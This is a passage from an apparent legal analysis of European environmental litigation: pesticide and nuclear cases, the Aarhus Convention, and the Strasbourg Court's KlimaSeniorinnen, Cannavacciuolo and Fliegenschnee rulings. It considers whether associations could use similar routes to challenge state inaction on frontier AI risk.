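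The Advocate General largely supported PAN Europe but did not accept its argument that the available data established harmful effects on hormones, according to PAN Europe's *Advocate General slams Commission's handling of Cypermethrin case*. The result was also more modest than PAN Europe's headline suggests, because the Court annulled the refusal to reconsider the renewal, not the renewal itself. In 2026 the Commission responded by starting another administrative procedure instead of banning cypermethrin. In *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, PAN Europe condemned this as a delay.

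### Glyphosate and the missed deadlines

A month before the cypermethrin ruling, three organisations won cases that required no toxicology. The EU first approves a pesticide ingredient for at most 10 years and can renew the approval for up to 15. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission may temporarily extend an approval that would expire before it decides on renewal, but only if the delay is due to reasons beyond the applicant's control. The Commission had extended the approval of glyphosate four times and of dimoxystrobin six times.

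The organisations argued that the Commission was routinely using an exceptional power. In November 2025 the General Court of the European Union annulled the Commission's refusals to review the extensions of approvals for glyphosate (*Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission*, 2025), dimoxystrobin and boscalid. According to PAN Europe's *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission*, the Commission may not grant extensions automatically or systematically.

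The victory came too late to affect glyphosate's extension because the Commission had already renewed the approval for ten years in 2023. PAN Europe, ClientEarth and four other organisations requested an internal review of the renewal in January 2024. The Commission refused on 26 June, as Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* reported, and the organisations went to court. Bayer, which sells glyphosate, has joined the case on the Commission's side, according to PAN Europe's *Bayer joins EU Commission to defend glyphosate in EU Court*. ClientEarth still described the case as pending in early 2026.

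The challenge to the renewal of glyphosate's approval will probably be harder to win than either of the earlier pesticide cases. EFSA had raised critical concerns about cypermethrin but reported none for glyphosate in 2023, so the organisations cannot simply argue that the Commission ignored EFSA's advice. They say the official assessment was scientifically inadequate, and they have to raise serious doubts about EFSA's own work, as TestBioTech tried to do.

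They may also lack some of the evidence. In December 2020 ClientEarth asked the Commission for documents about the approvals of cypermethrin and mancozeb, a fungicide. The Commission refused access to some of the documents in July 2021. According to *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026), the General Court ruled in ClientEarth's favour on 25 March 2026, more than five years after the request. By then PAN Europe had won its case about cypermethrin. A right to documents that takes years to enforce is of limited use to an organisation facing the eight-week deadline for internal review.

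The same problem persists in the German diesel cases. Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked for official files on defeat devices in more than 120 vehicle models. In November 2026 it reported that the Schleswig court had rejected a lawsuit by Mercedes and that the files would have to be disclosed.

### Keeping old reactors running

The nuclear cases concerned missing procedures, so the judges did not have to decide how safe a reactor was. In 2003 Belgium passed a law to close its reactors after 40 years. Doel 1, near Antwerp, stopped producing electricity in February 2015, and Doel 2 was due to stop that December. In June 2015 the Belgian parliament gave both another ten years. The extension involved about €700 million of modernisation work, but nobody had first carried out an environmental impact assessment or consulted the public.

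Two Belgian environmental federations asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the extension law, and that court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The federations did not have to prove that the old reactors were dangerous, whereas the Strasbourg Court had rejected complaints from people living near Swiss nuclear plants partly because they could not show an imminent danger. The main question in the Belgian case was whether the extension and the work it required were a "project" under the EU's directive on impact assessment. In July 2019, in case C-411/17, the Court of Justice held that they were, and that Belgium should have assessed their environmental effects before parliament adopted the law.

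This challenge to a statute succeeded, even though the EU Courts have refused to review legislation. Unlike a general law, the Belgian statute decided the future of two named reactors. The directive exempted projects that a legislature approves in detail by a specific law only if the legislative process achieved the directive's aims, including supplying environmental information. The Compliance Committee had reasoned similarly about Crossrail, a railway under London. It considered that the British Parliament was acting as a public authority, not as a legislature, when it authorised that project by statute. So a government cannot be sure of escaping Aarhus by asking parliament to approve a single power station. This reasoning would not cover a general law on nuclear safety or the absence of one.

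The reactors kept operating after the federations won. The Court of Justice allowed Belgium's Constitutional Court to keep the law in force temporarily if closure would create a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, so that the authorities could carry out the missing assessment, which they did late.

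The Dutch reactor at Borssele raised the question of when the public must be consulted. It began operating in 1973 with a licence that had no end date, but its first safety report assumed a design life of 40 years. Haverkamp (2018), in *Summary of the final findings of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, writes that governments moved the closing date from 2003 to 2013 and then agreed with the operator on 2033. The agreement provided for possible compensation to the operator. WISE International (2025), an anti-nuclear organisation, notes that the extension did not include an environmental impact assessment.

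Greenpeace Netherlands complained in 2014, and the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2018) went against the Netherlands. ClientEarth's *New findings: Aarhus Convention applies to life-time extensions of major projects* (2019) explains that the government had effectively extended the reactor's life by its agreement with the operator. The public had never had a say while all options were open. The Dutch authorities did invite comments before they amended the licence in March 2013, but people could comment then on how the reactor should run until 2033, with little chance to address whether it should run that long.

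The Committee's findings had some effect on later decisions. According to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, the Dutch government proposed to change the law to require a public procedure for every licence amendment about a nuclear plant's operating or design life. When the government wanted to amend the Nuclear Energy Act to let Borssele run beyond 2033, it began with an environmental assessment. That assessment, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy's *Environmental Impact Assessment Amendment of the Nuclear Energy Act* (2024), discusses both Aarhus and the Doel ruling.

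The Committee later reached a similar conclusion about Spain, which had extended the life of two reactors at Almaraz by ministerial order in July 2020. A Portuguese political party brought the complaint, and Landmark Chambers' *ACCC/C/2020/183 (Spain)* reports that the Committee agreed with the party that people in Spain and Portugal should have been able to participate before the order was issued.

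The Borssele findings are relevant to AI because developers and governments also make informal commitments before any formal approval. If a government promised a developer access to public data and electricity for a new model, but consulted the public only when the model was ready for release, the objection from Borssele would apply quite well.

### How far judges defer to experts

The disputes differ in what the judges had to decide, and this explains the results better than how dangerous the technology was.

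| Dispute | Decision | What the organisation had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen software | KBA's approval of an update | The software met the definition of a defeat device and no exception applied | Won; not final in September 2025 |
| Modified soybean | Commission's authorisation | Serious doubts about EFSA's safety assessment | Lost |
| DEHP | Commission's authorisation | A legal error, or a manifest error in weighing benefits, risks and alternatives | Lost |
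| Cypermethrin | Commission's renewal | The Commission had not justified the renewal in the face of EFSA's concerns | Won a reconsideration |
| Glyphosate extension | Commission's temporary extension | The Commission had not met the conditions for extending | Won a reconsideration |
| Doel | Extension by statute | Parliament had acted without an impact assessment | Won; reactors kept running |
| Borssele | Extension by agreement and licence | The public had no say while all options were open | Finding of non-compliance |

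Judges deferred most clearly to the scientific assessment of the soybean and to the Commission's weighing of costs and benefits for DEHP. The General Court also deferred on precautions against cypermethrin, but the Court of Justice corrected it. Aarhus does not settle how closely a national court must review such questions. English courts traditionally intervene on the substance of a decision only if it is irrational. In 2010 the Compliance Committee doubted whether this was enough to satisfy Article 9(2), but it did not find a breach on that point.

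In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered what judges should do when experts have no agreed method. The case concerned the risk that wind turbines would kill red kites. Biologists disagreed about how to count the birds and calculate their risk of collision. The court held that once judges have clarified the matter as far as current science allows, they may accept the authority's view if it is plausible. But it added that the legislature could not leave authorities and courts without standards indefinitely.

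Frontier AI resembles the red kite case more than the Volkswagen case, because specialists do not agree on how to measure the probability that a model will escape its developer's control. A court applying only a general duty of safety would therefore probably accept any plausible view from the regulator. A statute could give judges more specific rules to apply by requiring particular tests, or by prohibiting release when the regulator's scientific advisers have raised a serious concern that the regulator cannot answer.

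All seven disputes also involved an identifiable decision, a binding rule and an organisation that could find out enough to state its case. For example, the authorities had published EFSA's conclusions and the laws on Doel, and the temperatures at which Volkswagen's software reduced the emission controls became known during the German proceedings. An AI developer may be the only one with the results of its safety tests. If the regulator never has to obtain those results, an organisation that asks for the regulator's file will learn very little, however generous the rules on standing are.

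## How KlimaSeniorinnen used the Aarhus Convention

The main complaint in *KlimaSeniorinnen* was that the rules were too weak, whereas the organisations that won cases about software, pesticides and reactors could all identify a rule that an authority had broken. The Aarhus Convention gives nobody a right to sue over weak rules, but the Strasbourg Court heard the complaint and relied partly on Aarhus to explain why an association could bring it.

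Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of older women who want Switzerland to do more about climate change. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), it has more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. In November 2016 the association and four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942, asked the Swiss government and three federal bodies to work towards cutting emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50 per cent by 2030. They also asked the authorities to properly enforce the existing climate law, which had a target of 20 per cent by 2020. The environment department rejected the request because, in its view, no individual's legal position was at stake. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed an appeal in 2018, pointing out that climate change also harms small children,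 city dwellers, farming and winter tourism. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in May 2020 because it thought there was still time to keep warming within the Paris climate agreement's limit, so the threat to the women's rights was not yet intense enough. The women and the association had cited Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention, but the Supreme Court said in one sentence that it made no difference.

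On 9 April 2024 the Strasbourg Court's 17-judge Grand Chamber ruled that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private and family life, and Article 6, which includes a right of access to a court. The association won on both articles, but the Court declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible.

### Aarhus in Strasbourg before 2024

The Strasbourg Court can enforce only the European Convention on Human Rights, which contains no right to a healthy environment. But the Court tries to interpret it consistently with other international law, and by 2024 had been citing Aarhus for about twenty years. Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, explains that the Court mainly used Aarhus to work out what procedures states owe people when an environmental danger affects their human rights.

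*Taşkin v. Turkey* (2004) and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) both concerned gold extraction with cyanide. In cases like these, the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must study the danger in advance, let the public see the conclusions, and let the people concerned go to court. Turkey has never joined Aarhus, and in September 2025 the Court counted it among the five member states outside the treaty. Because the treaty did not bind Turkey, the Court was using Aarhus as evidence of what a decent procedure looks like.

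Article 6 guarantees access to a court only in disputes about "civil" rights, such as a claimant's property or physical safety. An association that wants to protect the environment for everyone's benefit has no such right of its own. In 2006 the Court acknowledged that, on a strict reading, Article 6 did not cover a lawsuit by Collectif Stop Melox, a French association that opposed a nuclear fuel plant. It applied Article 6 anyway because associations now play an important part in defending causes before the courts, and it noted the importance of Aarhus.

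The Court was much less willing to hear an organisation's complaint about harm to health or homes, because it thought only people could suffer such harm. In 1999, for example, it held that having a registered office near a steelworks did not make Greenpeace Luxembourg a victim of the pollution. An association could insist on fair procedures, but could not complain that the state had failed to protect people from the danger itself.

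### Why the four women failed

The Court's reasoning on standing, in paragraphs 483 to 503 of the judgment, starts with individuals. A victim normally has to show that the state's conduct directly affects her, or that there is a real risk it will. Climate change arguably puts everyone in this position to some degree, so a huge number of people could apply to Strasbourg, and the Court feared admitting an *actio popularis*.

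The Court was concerned that if it accepted too many applicants, people could use the courts to change general climate policy at the expense of elected institutions, but that if it accepted too few, people might have no remedy in Strasbourg even when their government was obviously failing them. It also observed that the people who stand to suffer most from climate change, including future generations, have little influence over decisions today.

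The Court sometimes lets people challenge a law before anyone applies it to them, if they belong to a class of people it may affect. It refused to use this category for climate change because the class would contain virtually everybody. Instead, it set a threshold that it called "especially high". An individual must show that climate change exposes her to especially severe effects, and that she has a pressing need for individual protection because there are no adequate measures to reduce the harm.

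The women's evidence shows how high the threshold is. One of them, who wore a pacemaker, had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day. Another had a medical certificate saying that her heart condition and medication were incompatible with heatwaves, and she spent hot days at home with the blinds down. The applicants also cited figures showing that older women accounted for nearly 90 per cent of Switzerland's heat-related deaths in August 2018.

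The Court accepted that older women are particularly vulnerable and that heatwaves affected these applicants' quality of life. But it was not satisfied that any of them had a critical condition that neither public measures, such as heat warnings, nor their own reasonable precautions could relieve. A woman who copes by staying indoors all summer therefore weakens her case, which is a slightly odd result.

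### The turn to associations

The Court made it extremely hard for individuals to apply but easier for associations. It reasoned that people faced with complicated official decisions can sometimes defend their interests effectively only by joining together. Climate cases are expensive and technical, and an association can also speak for people too young to vote or not yet born.

The Court cited Aarhus here mostly as evidence that European states already accept lawsuits by associations. Of the 46 parties to the European Convention, 41 had joined Aarhus. The Court also cited the EU case law that had opened national courts to environmental organisations, and a 2019 study that found broad standing, in law and in practice, in 13 of the then 28 EU countries. The Court's own survey of 38 states found that at least 34 let environmental associations sue to protect the environment or people a particular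 hazard may affect. Almost all of these states required the association's purposes to match the interest it wanted to defend, and 11 required it to have existed or been active for some time.

This is good evidence about environmental lawsuits in general, but weaker evidence about lawsuits over a country's whole climate policy. According to the same survey, courts in only five states (Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands) had considered whether an association could bring such a case. Seven other states would probably not allow it, and most of the rest had no conclusive case law. The European Court of Human Rights described the matter as still developing and did not claim a consensus.

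The Court also had to explain how an association, which cannot itself suffer from heat, could bring a complaint about it. It relied on its case law, which distinguishes being a victim from representing one. In *Câmpeanu* (2014), it had let a Romanian organisation bring a case on behalf of a man who had died, although he had never authorised it to act for him. Those circumstances were exceptional, and the Court decided that climate change was special enough to justify a similar approach. It gave associations standing to represent people whose rights climate change affects now or may severely affect in future.

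### Paragraph 501 and the three-part test

In paragraph 501 the Court found it "pertinent to have regard to" Aarhus, but gave several reasons for caution. Governments designed Aarhus to increase public participation in environmental matters, whereas the European Convention protects the human rights of individuals. The Court also thought that Aarhus was meant for problems, such as a factory polluting a river, that are more "linear and localised" than climate change.

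The Court was mainly worried about the presumption in Aarhus that a qualifying environmental organisation has an interest in the decision it challenges. It thought that copying this presumption would introduce an *actio popularis*.

So the Court wrote its own test in paragraph 502. An association that complains about a state's failure to protect people from climate change must meet three conditions.

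1. It is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there.
2. Its statutes give it a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country, including by collective action against threats from climate change.
3. It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people in that country whose lives, health or well-being climate change specifically threatens or harms.

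To decide whether an association qualifies, the Court considers factors such as its non-profit character, activities, membership and governance, and whether hearing its case would serve the proper administration of justice. The people it represents do not have to meet the test for individual victims. This exemption probably decided the case, because the four members whose circumstances the Court examined had all failed that test.

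The KlimaSeniorinnen met the conditions fairly easily. Their association had a suitable purpose and many members, who were among the people most at risk from heat. The Court also counted it in the association's favour that the individual applicants had been unable to get a hearing in Switzerland.

| | Aarhus | The Strasbourg Court's test |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must show | That it promotes environmental protection and meets national requirements; under Article 9(3), that it meets any national criteria for going to court | That it is lawfully established or may act in the country, exists to defend people's human rights, including against climate change, and is qualified and representative |
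| For whom it acts | The public interest in the environment; it need not represent any particular person | Its members or other people in the country whom climate change threatens or harms |
| What it may challenge | Permits and similar decisions, and breaches of national environmental law by authorities or private parties | A state's failure to protect people adequately from climate change, including a failure to make adequate law |
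| What it must prove to win | That somebody broke the law | That the state violated a human right |

An organisation can pass the Aarhus test but fail the one in Strasbourg. A bird protection society, for example, would probably qualify under Aarhus, but its statutes may not mention human rights. Peters infers from *Fliegenschnee* (2025) that official recognition as an environmental organisation may not be enough in Strasbourg either, because the Court doubted that a recognised Austrian organisation met its test.

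### Suing over the adequacy of a law

The two systems differ most in what an organisation may challenge. Under Aarhus, the KlimaSeniorinnen would have had to identify a rule that somebody had broken, but in Strasbourg they could ask whether Switzerland's rules were good enough.

The Court held that Article 8 gives individuals a right to effective state protection from serious harm that climate change causes to their lives, health, well-being and quality of life. A state must therefore adopt rules capable of mitigating climate change and apply them in practice. The judgment extended the positive obligation in cases such as *Öneryıldız* to climate change.

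Swiss climate law had serious gaps. The authorities had not worked out how much the country could still emit, through a carbon budget (a limit on total future emissions) or otherwise. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) notes that the Court also faulted Switzerland for missing its own 2020 target.

Some of this was legislative inaction. The Swiss parliament had passed a new climate law with a target for 2030, but voters rejected it in a referendum in June 2021. Nobody could have complained about the result under Aarhus, because an authority does not break the law by failing to apply a statute that never came into force. But the lack of adequate legislation could itself violate people's rights under the European Convention.

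The Court still left most of the choices to Switzerland. It did not set an emissions target or prescribe any measures. It gave states wide discretion over how to reduce emissions, but less over whether to commit to adequate aims. It left supervision to the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of representatives of the member states' governments.

### Access to a court

The finding under Article 6 was much closer to Aarhus. Article 6 does not entitle anyone to a court that can override legislation or make a parliament pass a law. Most of the original request to the Swiss authorities was for new targets and rules, so Article 6 did not cover that part. But the applicants had also asked the authorities to do what was necessary to reach the existing 20 per cent target, for instance by collecting overdue reports from the cantons on emissions from buildings. Article 6 covered this part of the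 request because it was a complaint of non-enforcement.

The Swiss courts had treated the whole action as an *actio popularis*. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that keeping judicial and legislative roles separate is a legitimate reason to limit access to the courts, but held that it did not justify refusing to hear the complaint about existing law. The Swiss judges had never decided whether the association had standing, and they had concluded that there was still time to act without properly examining the scientific evidence. Because the association also had no other way to get a hearing, the Court found that Switzerland had impaired "the very essence" of its right.

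The Court drew almost the same line between enforcing the law and making it as Article 9(3) of Aarhus does. The Court has no power to decide whether a state has broken Aarhus, and it did not say whether the Swiss Supreme Court was wrong to dismiss the argument based on that article. In practice, though, it gave the association much of what Article 9(3) is supposed to guarantee.

Wewerinke-Singh reads the ruling as setting a minimum standard that can override overly restrictive national standing rules. That may prove right, but the Court was criticising judges who had not considered the association's standing at all. It might be more lenient towards a national court that considered the question carefully and gave good reasons for denying standing.

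The four women also lost under Article 6, which is hard to explain. Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026) notes that the Court found a "direct and sufficient link" between the dispute and the rights of the association's members, but denied that the outcome would be directly decisive for these four members. The Swiss government had not disputed that they were victims for the purposes of this complaint. The Court seems to have wanted the same result under both articles.

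### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge, wrote the only separate opinion. He disagreed with nearly all of the judgment, but he accepted that climate change is grave and urgent. He also agreed that Switzerland had violated Article 6, though he would have found a violation of the women's rights.

Part of Eicke's objection rests on Article 34 of the European Convention, which allows a non-governmental organisation to apply if it claims to be a victim itself. This association did not suffer from heat. He was prepared to consider an exception where nobody could otherwise enforce an important right. But the majority, whose approach he called "the worst of both worlds", had rejected the women for lack of sufficient evidence. That implies that somebody with better evidence might succeed, in which case individuals could enforce the right themselves and there was no need to let associations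 do it.

This is a good criticism of the majority's argument, but a weaker objection to the result. Eicke himself thought no individual was ever likely to prove that a state's failure to cut emissions had affected them directly enough. If he was right, there was a strong case for an exception, and the majority's mistake was to justify it badly.

Eicke also accused the majority of creating the *actio popularis* that it said it was avoiding, since an association may act for people who are not its members, and none of them has to be a victim. He has a point, because when a danger threatens the whole population, an association can always find people to represent, so the test mainly limits who may speak for them. But the test does not let just anyone sue, and Aarhus makes much the same compromise by letting states decide which organisations qualify.

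His practical objections are harder to answer. Applicants must normally try their national courts before going to Strasbourg. If national law gives associations no standing, either the state has to change its law or the Strasbourg Court has to examine the evidence without help from any national judge. In paragraph 503, the Court says only that it may take into account whether the association's members, or other affected people, had access to a court.

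Eicke doubted that the Court could handle such evidence well. Switzerland's latest climate report to the United Nations was 297 pages long, and a team of 21 experts had reviewed an earlier submission. He also worried that long lawsuits would distract governments from reducing emissions, and that the Court might appear to condemn Swiss voters for how they had voted in the referendum.

The dissenting judge would have found only a violation of Article 6 and perhaps a procedural violation of Article 8. The Article 8 violation would have concerned access to a court and to the information people need to take part in making climate policy. Those subjects match the three pillars of the Aarhus Convention, so he would have kept the Strasbourg court roughly within the limits of that treaty, whereas the majority went beyond them.

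### Why only associations?

Other critics think the Court should have granted the individual women standing. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Who is afraid of actio popularis?*, doubts that Aarhus was a suitable model. Environmental organisations need special standing to enforce laws that give no individual any rights, but a human right belongs to particular people, so Hohnerlein sees no good reason why only an association should be able to enforce it.

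Hohnerlein prefers the approach of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held in its 2021 climate case that complainants must be individually affected but generally need not be affected differently from everybody else. Hohnerlein argues that judges can respect elected legislatures by being careful about what they order, whoever brings the case, and that the Strasbourg court can dismiss badly argued applications early.

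Verfassungsblog makes the related point that an *actio popularis* is a suit by someone who does not claim that the violation affects her personally. If it does affect her, her claim does not become an *actio popularis* just because it affects millions of other people too. On this view, the Court was really worried about its workload. It allocated 31,800 new applications to judges in 2025.

If so, the Court might have done better to say so openly, because workload is a reasonable concern and associations are a practical answer to it. More than 2,000 women can make one application together, with one set of lawyers and one body of scientific evidence. But associations are a poor substitute where the government bans or harasses them, as Belarus did with its anti-nuclear campaigners.

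### Was climate change ever outside Aarhus?

Besides declining to copy Aarhus, the Court remarked in paragraph 494 that the treaty does not cover climate litigation, and in paragraph 501 it contrasted climate change with the environmental problems the treaty addresses. Peters considers this questionable, since human-caused change in the atmosphere is plainly an environmental matter. The text of Aarhus supports her, because its definition of environmental information includes the state of "air and atmosphere".

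Peters also thinks the remark was unnecessary. *KlimaSeniorinnen* concerned legislation, which the treaty excludes whatever the subject, and the Court could have relied on that alone. The EU's General Court later did so in *GLAN*, without suggesting that climate policy was outside the EU's rules on Aarhus. A general exclusion of climate change would be much too broad, because governments take many climate decisions through plans, programmes and regulations that are not legislation in the treaty's sense.

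In *The Aarhus Convention's Relevance for Climate Litigation Through the Lens of KlimaSeniorinnen*, Eckes and Trapp reject the remark too, but they describe it as something the Court said in passing after relying heavily on Aarhus to widen standing. That is probably the best way to treat it. The Strasbourg Court has no authority over the meaning of Aarhus, so an organisation that wants to challenge a permit for an oil field or an airport can still use the treaty in its national courts.

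Before the judgment, Kelleher's *Systemic climate change litigation, standing rules and the Aarhus Convention* had argued that states needed to take their existing duties under Aarhus seriously in cases about their overall climate policy, and did not necessarily need new standing rules. If Swiss judges had taken those duties seriously, they might have heard the complaint about enforcing the 20 per cent target and might have avoided the Article 6 violation. It is less clear that even a generous reading of Aarhus could have helped with the missing legislation.

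### How much of the result Aarhus explains

Aarhus explains much of why the Court heard an association. It supplied much of the evidence that European states trust such bodies to sue, and the first two parts of the Court's test resemble the conditions for organisations in Article 2(5). But the requirement to represent people at risk and the state's duty to make adequate rules both come from the Court's own case law. Aarhus therefore does not explain why the association could challenge legislation.

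Aarhus was also not the main reason the Court relaxed its ordinary rules on victims. The Court stressed that climate change concerns all of humanity and will burden future generations. It seems to have meant this quite strictly, because in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), according to Wewerinke-Singh, it refused to extend the new test to associations complaining about hazardous waste dumping in Campania. If the treaty had been decisive, those associations should have had the stronger claim, since hazardous waste is a far more typical Aarhus subject than climate change.

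## Whether the Strasbourg route could already reach AI risk

An association would not strictly need a new treaty to challenge a European government's inaction on frontier AI in Strasbourg. *Öneryıldız* already obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, and *KlimaSeniorinnen* let an association complain that a country's rules were too weak. But the association would have to overcome *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, in which the Strasbourg Court limited the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule on standing to climate cases.

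### The waste fires of Campania

For decades, people illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in a part of southern Italy known as the Terra dei Fuochi, the land of fires. Dabrowska (2025), in *Victim or not?*, reports that the area covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Residents and five local associations complained that Italy had failed to protect people's lives and health.

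On 30 January 2025 the Court ruled in favour of residents but rejected the associations' complaints. It applied its usual rule that an association cannot complain of a danger to health, because only individuals can suffer one. In paragraph 220 it explained that it had made an exception for the KlimaSeniorinnen because of "the special feature of climate change as a common concern of humankind" and the need to share burdens between generations. The Court found no other special reason to let the Italian associations act for their members. The members could have applied in their own names, as other residents had, and nobody had argued that they were too vulnerable to do so.

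Dabrowska, whose organisation, ClientEarth, intervened in both cases, reports that Judge Krenc wrote separately to question the distinction, observing that widespread pollution can also be urgent, severe and irreversible. That seems right, and poisoned groundwater burdens the next generation too. The Court's point about the members is more convincing, because residents of Campania could bring the case themselves, whereas the four Swiss women could not. Someone worried about AI is in much the same position as the Swiss women, so a lawyer could argue that *Cannavacciuolo* does not settle the matter.

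She could not easily use the residents' route. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the Court found an "imminent risk" to life without requiring the residents to prove that the pollution had damaged their health. They only had to live in the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as affected. A danger that nearly three million people share can therefore be personal enough for Strasbourg if it is confined to a defined area, but the danger from an AI model is not. Bernasconi's *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato* (2025) adds that a later judgment significantly limited this advance.

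Individuals have done no better in climate cases. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* counts five climate rulings that year, none of which accepted an individual as a victim. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) describes what may be the next major test case, brought by a man with multiple sclerosis whose symptoms worsen in the heat. It is hard to think of a medical condition that would similarly make an AI system escaping human control a personal danger, although someone with a weak immune system might try to argue this about an engineered virus.

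### The neighbours of two Swiss reactors

The Court heard cases about improbable catastrophes long before it heard any about climate change. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living four or five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its operating licence. In *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), neighbours of the Beznau II reactor wanted much the same. Swiss law left these decisions to the government, so both groups relied on the right of access to a court under Article 6.

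The neighbours lost both cases, by 12 votes to 8 and by 12 votes to 5. Article 6 applied only if the licence was directly decisive for their right to physical safety, and the Court thought the connection too remote. They had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Judge Pettiti, dissenting in the earlier case, asked whether the local population had to be irradiated before it could go to court. In *Athanassoglou*, the later case, the Court added that the neighbours were objecting to nuclear power in general, which each state should regulate through its own democratic processes.

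A reactor accident is probably the closest thing in the Court's case law to an AI catastrophe. The Court relaxed its imminence requirement in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but it did so for climate change, and for harm that is real and highly probable unless the state acts. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent could not meet even that standard, although no regulator would license a reactor with a 5 per cent chance of meltdown. The Aarhus Convention is more favourable to people who would be harmed only by a very unlikely accident, as the findings on Hinkley Point C showed.

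*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* argues that the Court must keep to requirements of this kind if it is to stay consistent with its older environmental cases. The harm would have to be severe, unusually intense, specific to the applicant and close in time. The paper also argues that the Court cannot adopt a strong version of the precautionary principle, presumably one that would oblige states to act before the science is certain. It leaves open that judges could depart from these limits, but only by breaking with precedent. An AI case would require them to depart from most of the limits at once.

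### What *Fliegenschnee* requires of an association

Even climate cases usually fail before the Court examines their merits. ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) lists eight that failed this way before *Fliegenschnee v. Austria*. In that case, the environmental organisation Global 2000 and three individuals had asked a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels in stages between 2025 and 2040. The minister answered that she had no power to order the ban, and the Austrian courts agreed.

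In *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights left open whether the organisation Global 2000 had standing, though Peters reads the decision as denying it. Austria had recognised Global 2000 under the law that it amended to prepare for joining Aarhus. The judges took this recognition to show that the organisation existed lawfully and worked to protect the environment, but not that it defended human rights or represented people at risk. Global 2000 had not sent the Court its statutes or details of its membership.

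That was rather hard on Global 2000. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) points out that Global 2000 had applied before the Court announced its test for associations, and that the Court had recently accepted a Norwegian organisation that was not a membership body. An association founded today to work on AI can easily avoid the problem by including the defence of human rights in its statutes and enclosing the statutes with its application.

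An association bringing a case over AI risk would find the rest of the Global 2000 decision harder to satisfy. Article 8 does not entitle applicants to a particular measure from a particular authority under a law of their choice. The Court examines a state's climate framework as a whole. Global 2000 had an official report predicting that Austria would cut the relevant emissions by 27 per cent by 2030, when EU law required 48 per cent. This was not enough, because the organisation had not explained what was wrong with the framework or said that it had tried any other remedy. An association that asked a ministry to ban the release of models above some level of capability would probably lose in the same way, even with a critical report from the government's own testing institute.

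So it would have to challenge the whole framework, and the Court would have trouble knowing what to measure. In climate cases, the Court asks whether the state has set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget or equivalent, whether it has interim targets and is meeting them, and whether it updates them and acts in good time. The Court can check most of this against tonnes of greenhouse gas. AI risk has no comparable unit, so the Court would have to fall back on the looser requirements in *Öneryıldız* about licensing, operation and supervision.

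Those requirements might be enough against a state with no relevant rules. Austria's Constitutional Court accepted during the *Fliegenschnee* litigation that a state's discretion does not extend to providing no protection or taking manifestly inadequate measures. If the government had passed some AI law, the association would be arguing about how much safety is enough.

### How far AI resembles climate change

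*Cannavacciuolo* allows for other "special considerations", so an AI association would have to show that it has some. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) explains at length why climate change needed its own approach, so it is a natural guide to what might count. The table compares the features that mattered in that case, two of which are in tension.

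| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concern of humankind | The UN climate treaty uses these words | The worst outcomes would affect everyone, but no comparable treaty makes this a common concern | Unclear |
| Scientific consensus | No government in the Swiss case contested the main findings | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is | Weaker |
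| Agreed state commitments | The Paris Agreement and national targets | No agreed limit on risk | Weaker |
| Irreversibility | Some damage is already permanent, and more will follow | The worst outcomes would be permanent and could be sudden | Stronger, if the danger is real |
| Burden on future people | They will suffer more and have no vote | Much of the danger falls on people alive now | Weaker |
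| Causation through many actors | Countless sources in every country | A small number of developers | Stronger on causation, weaker on standing |
| Jurisdiction | Every state can cut its own emissions | Most leading developers are in countries outside the European Convention | Weaker |

**Evidence and commitments.** In paragraph 436 the Court took as established, among other things, that climate change seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, and that their current efforts fall short. It could do so because it had reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an expert body with formal procedures for reviewing, approving and correcting its work.

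The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025. It recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible while others thought it likely. A government's lawyers would certainly cite this disagreement. An association would find it easier to prove the danger of misuse, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks.

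In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. This helps to show that a state knew about the risk, which matters under *Öneryıldız*, but it does not specify what the state must do. The Court limits states' discretion over their climate aims partly because they have already committed themselves to those aims. Without a similar commitment on AI, a state facing a complaint would probably have wide discretion over its aims as well as its methods.

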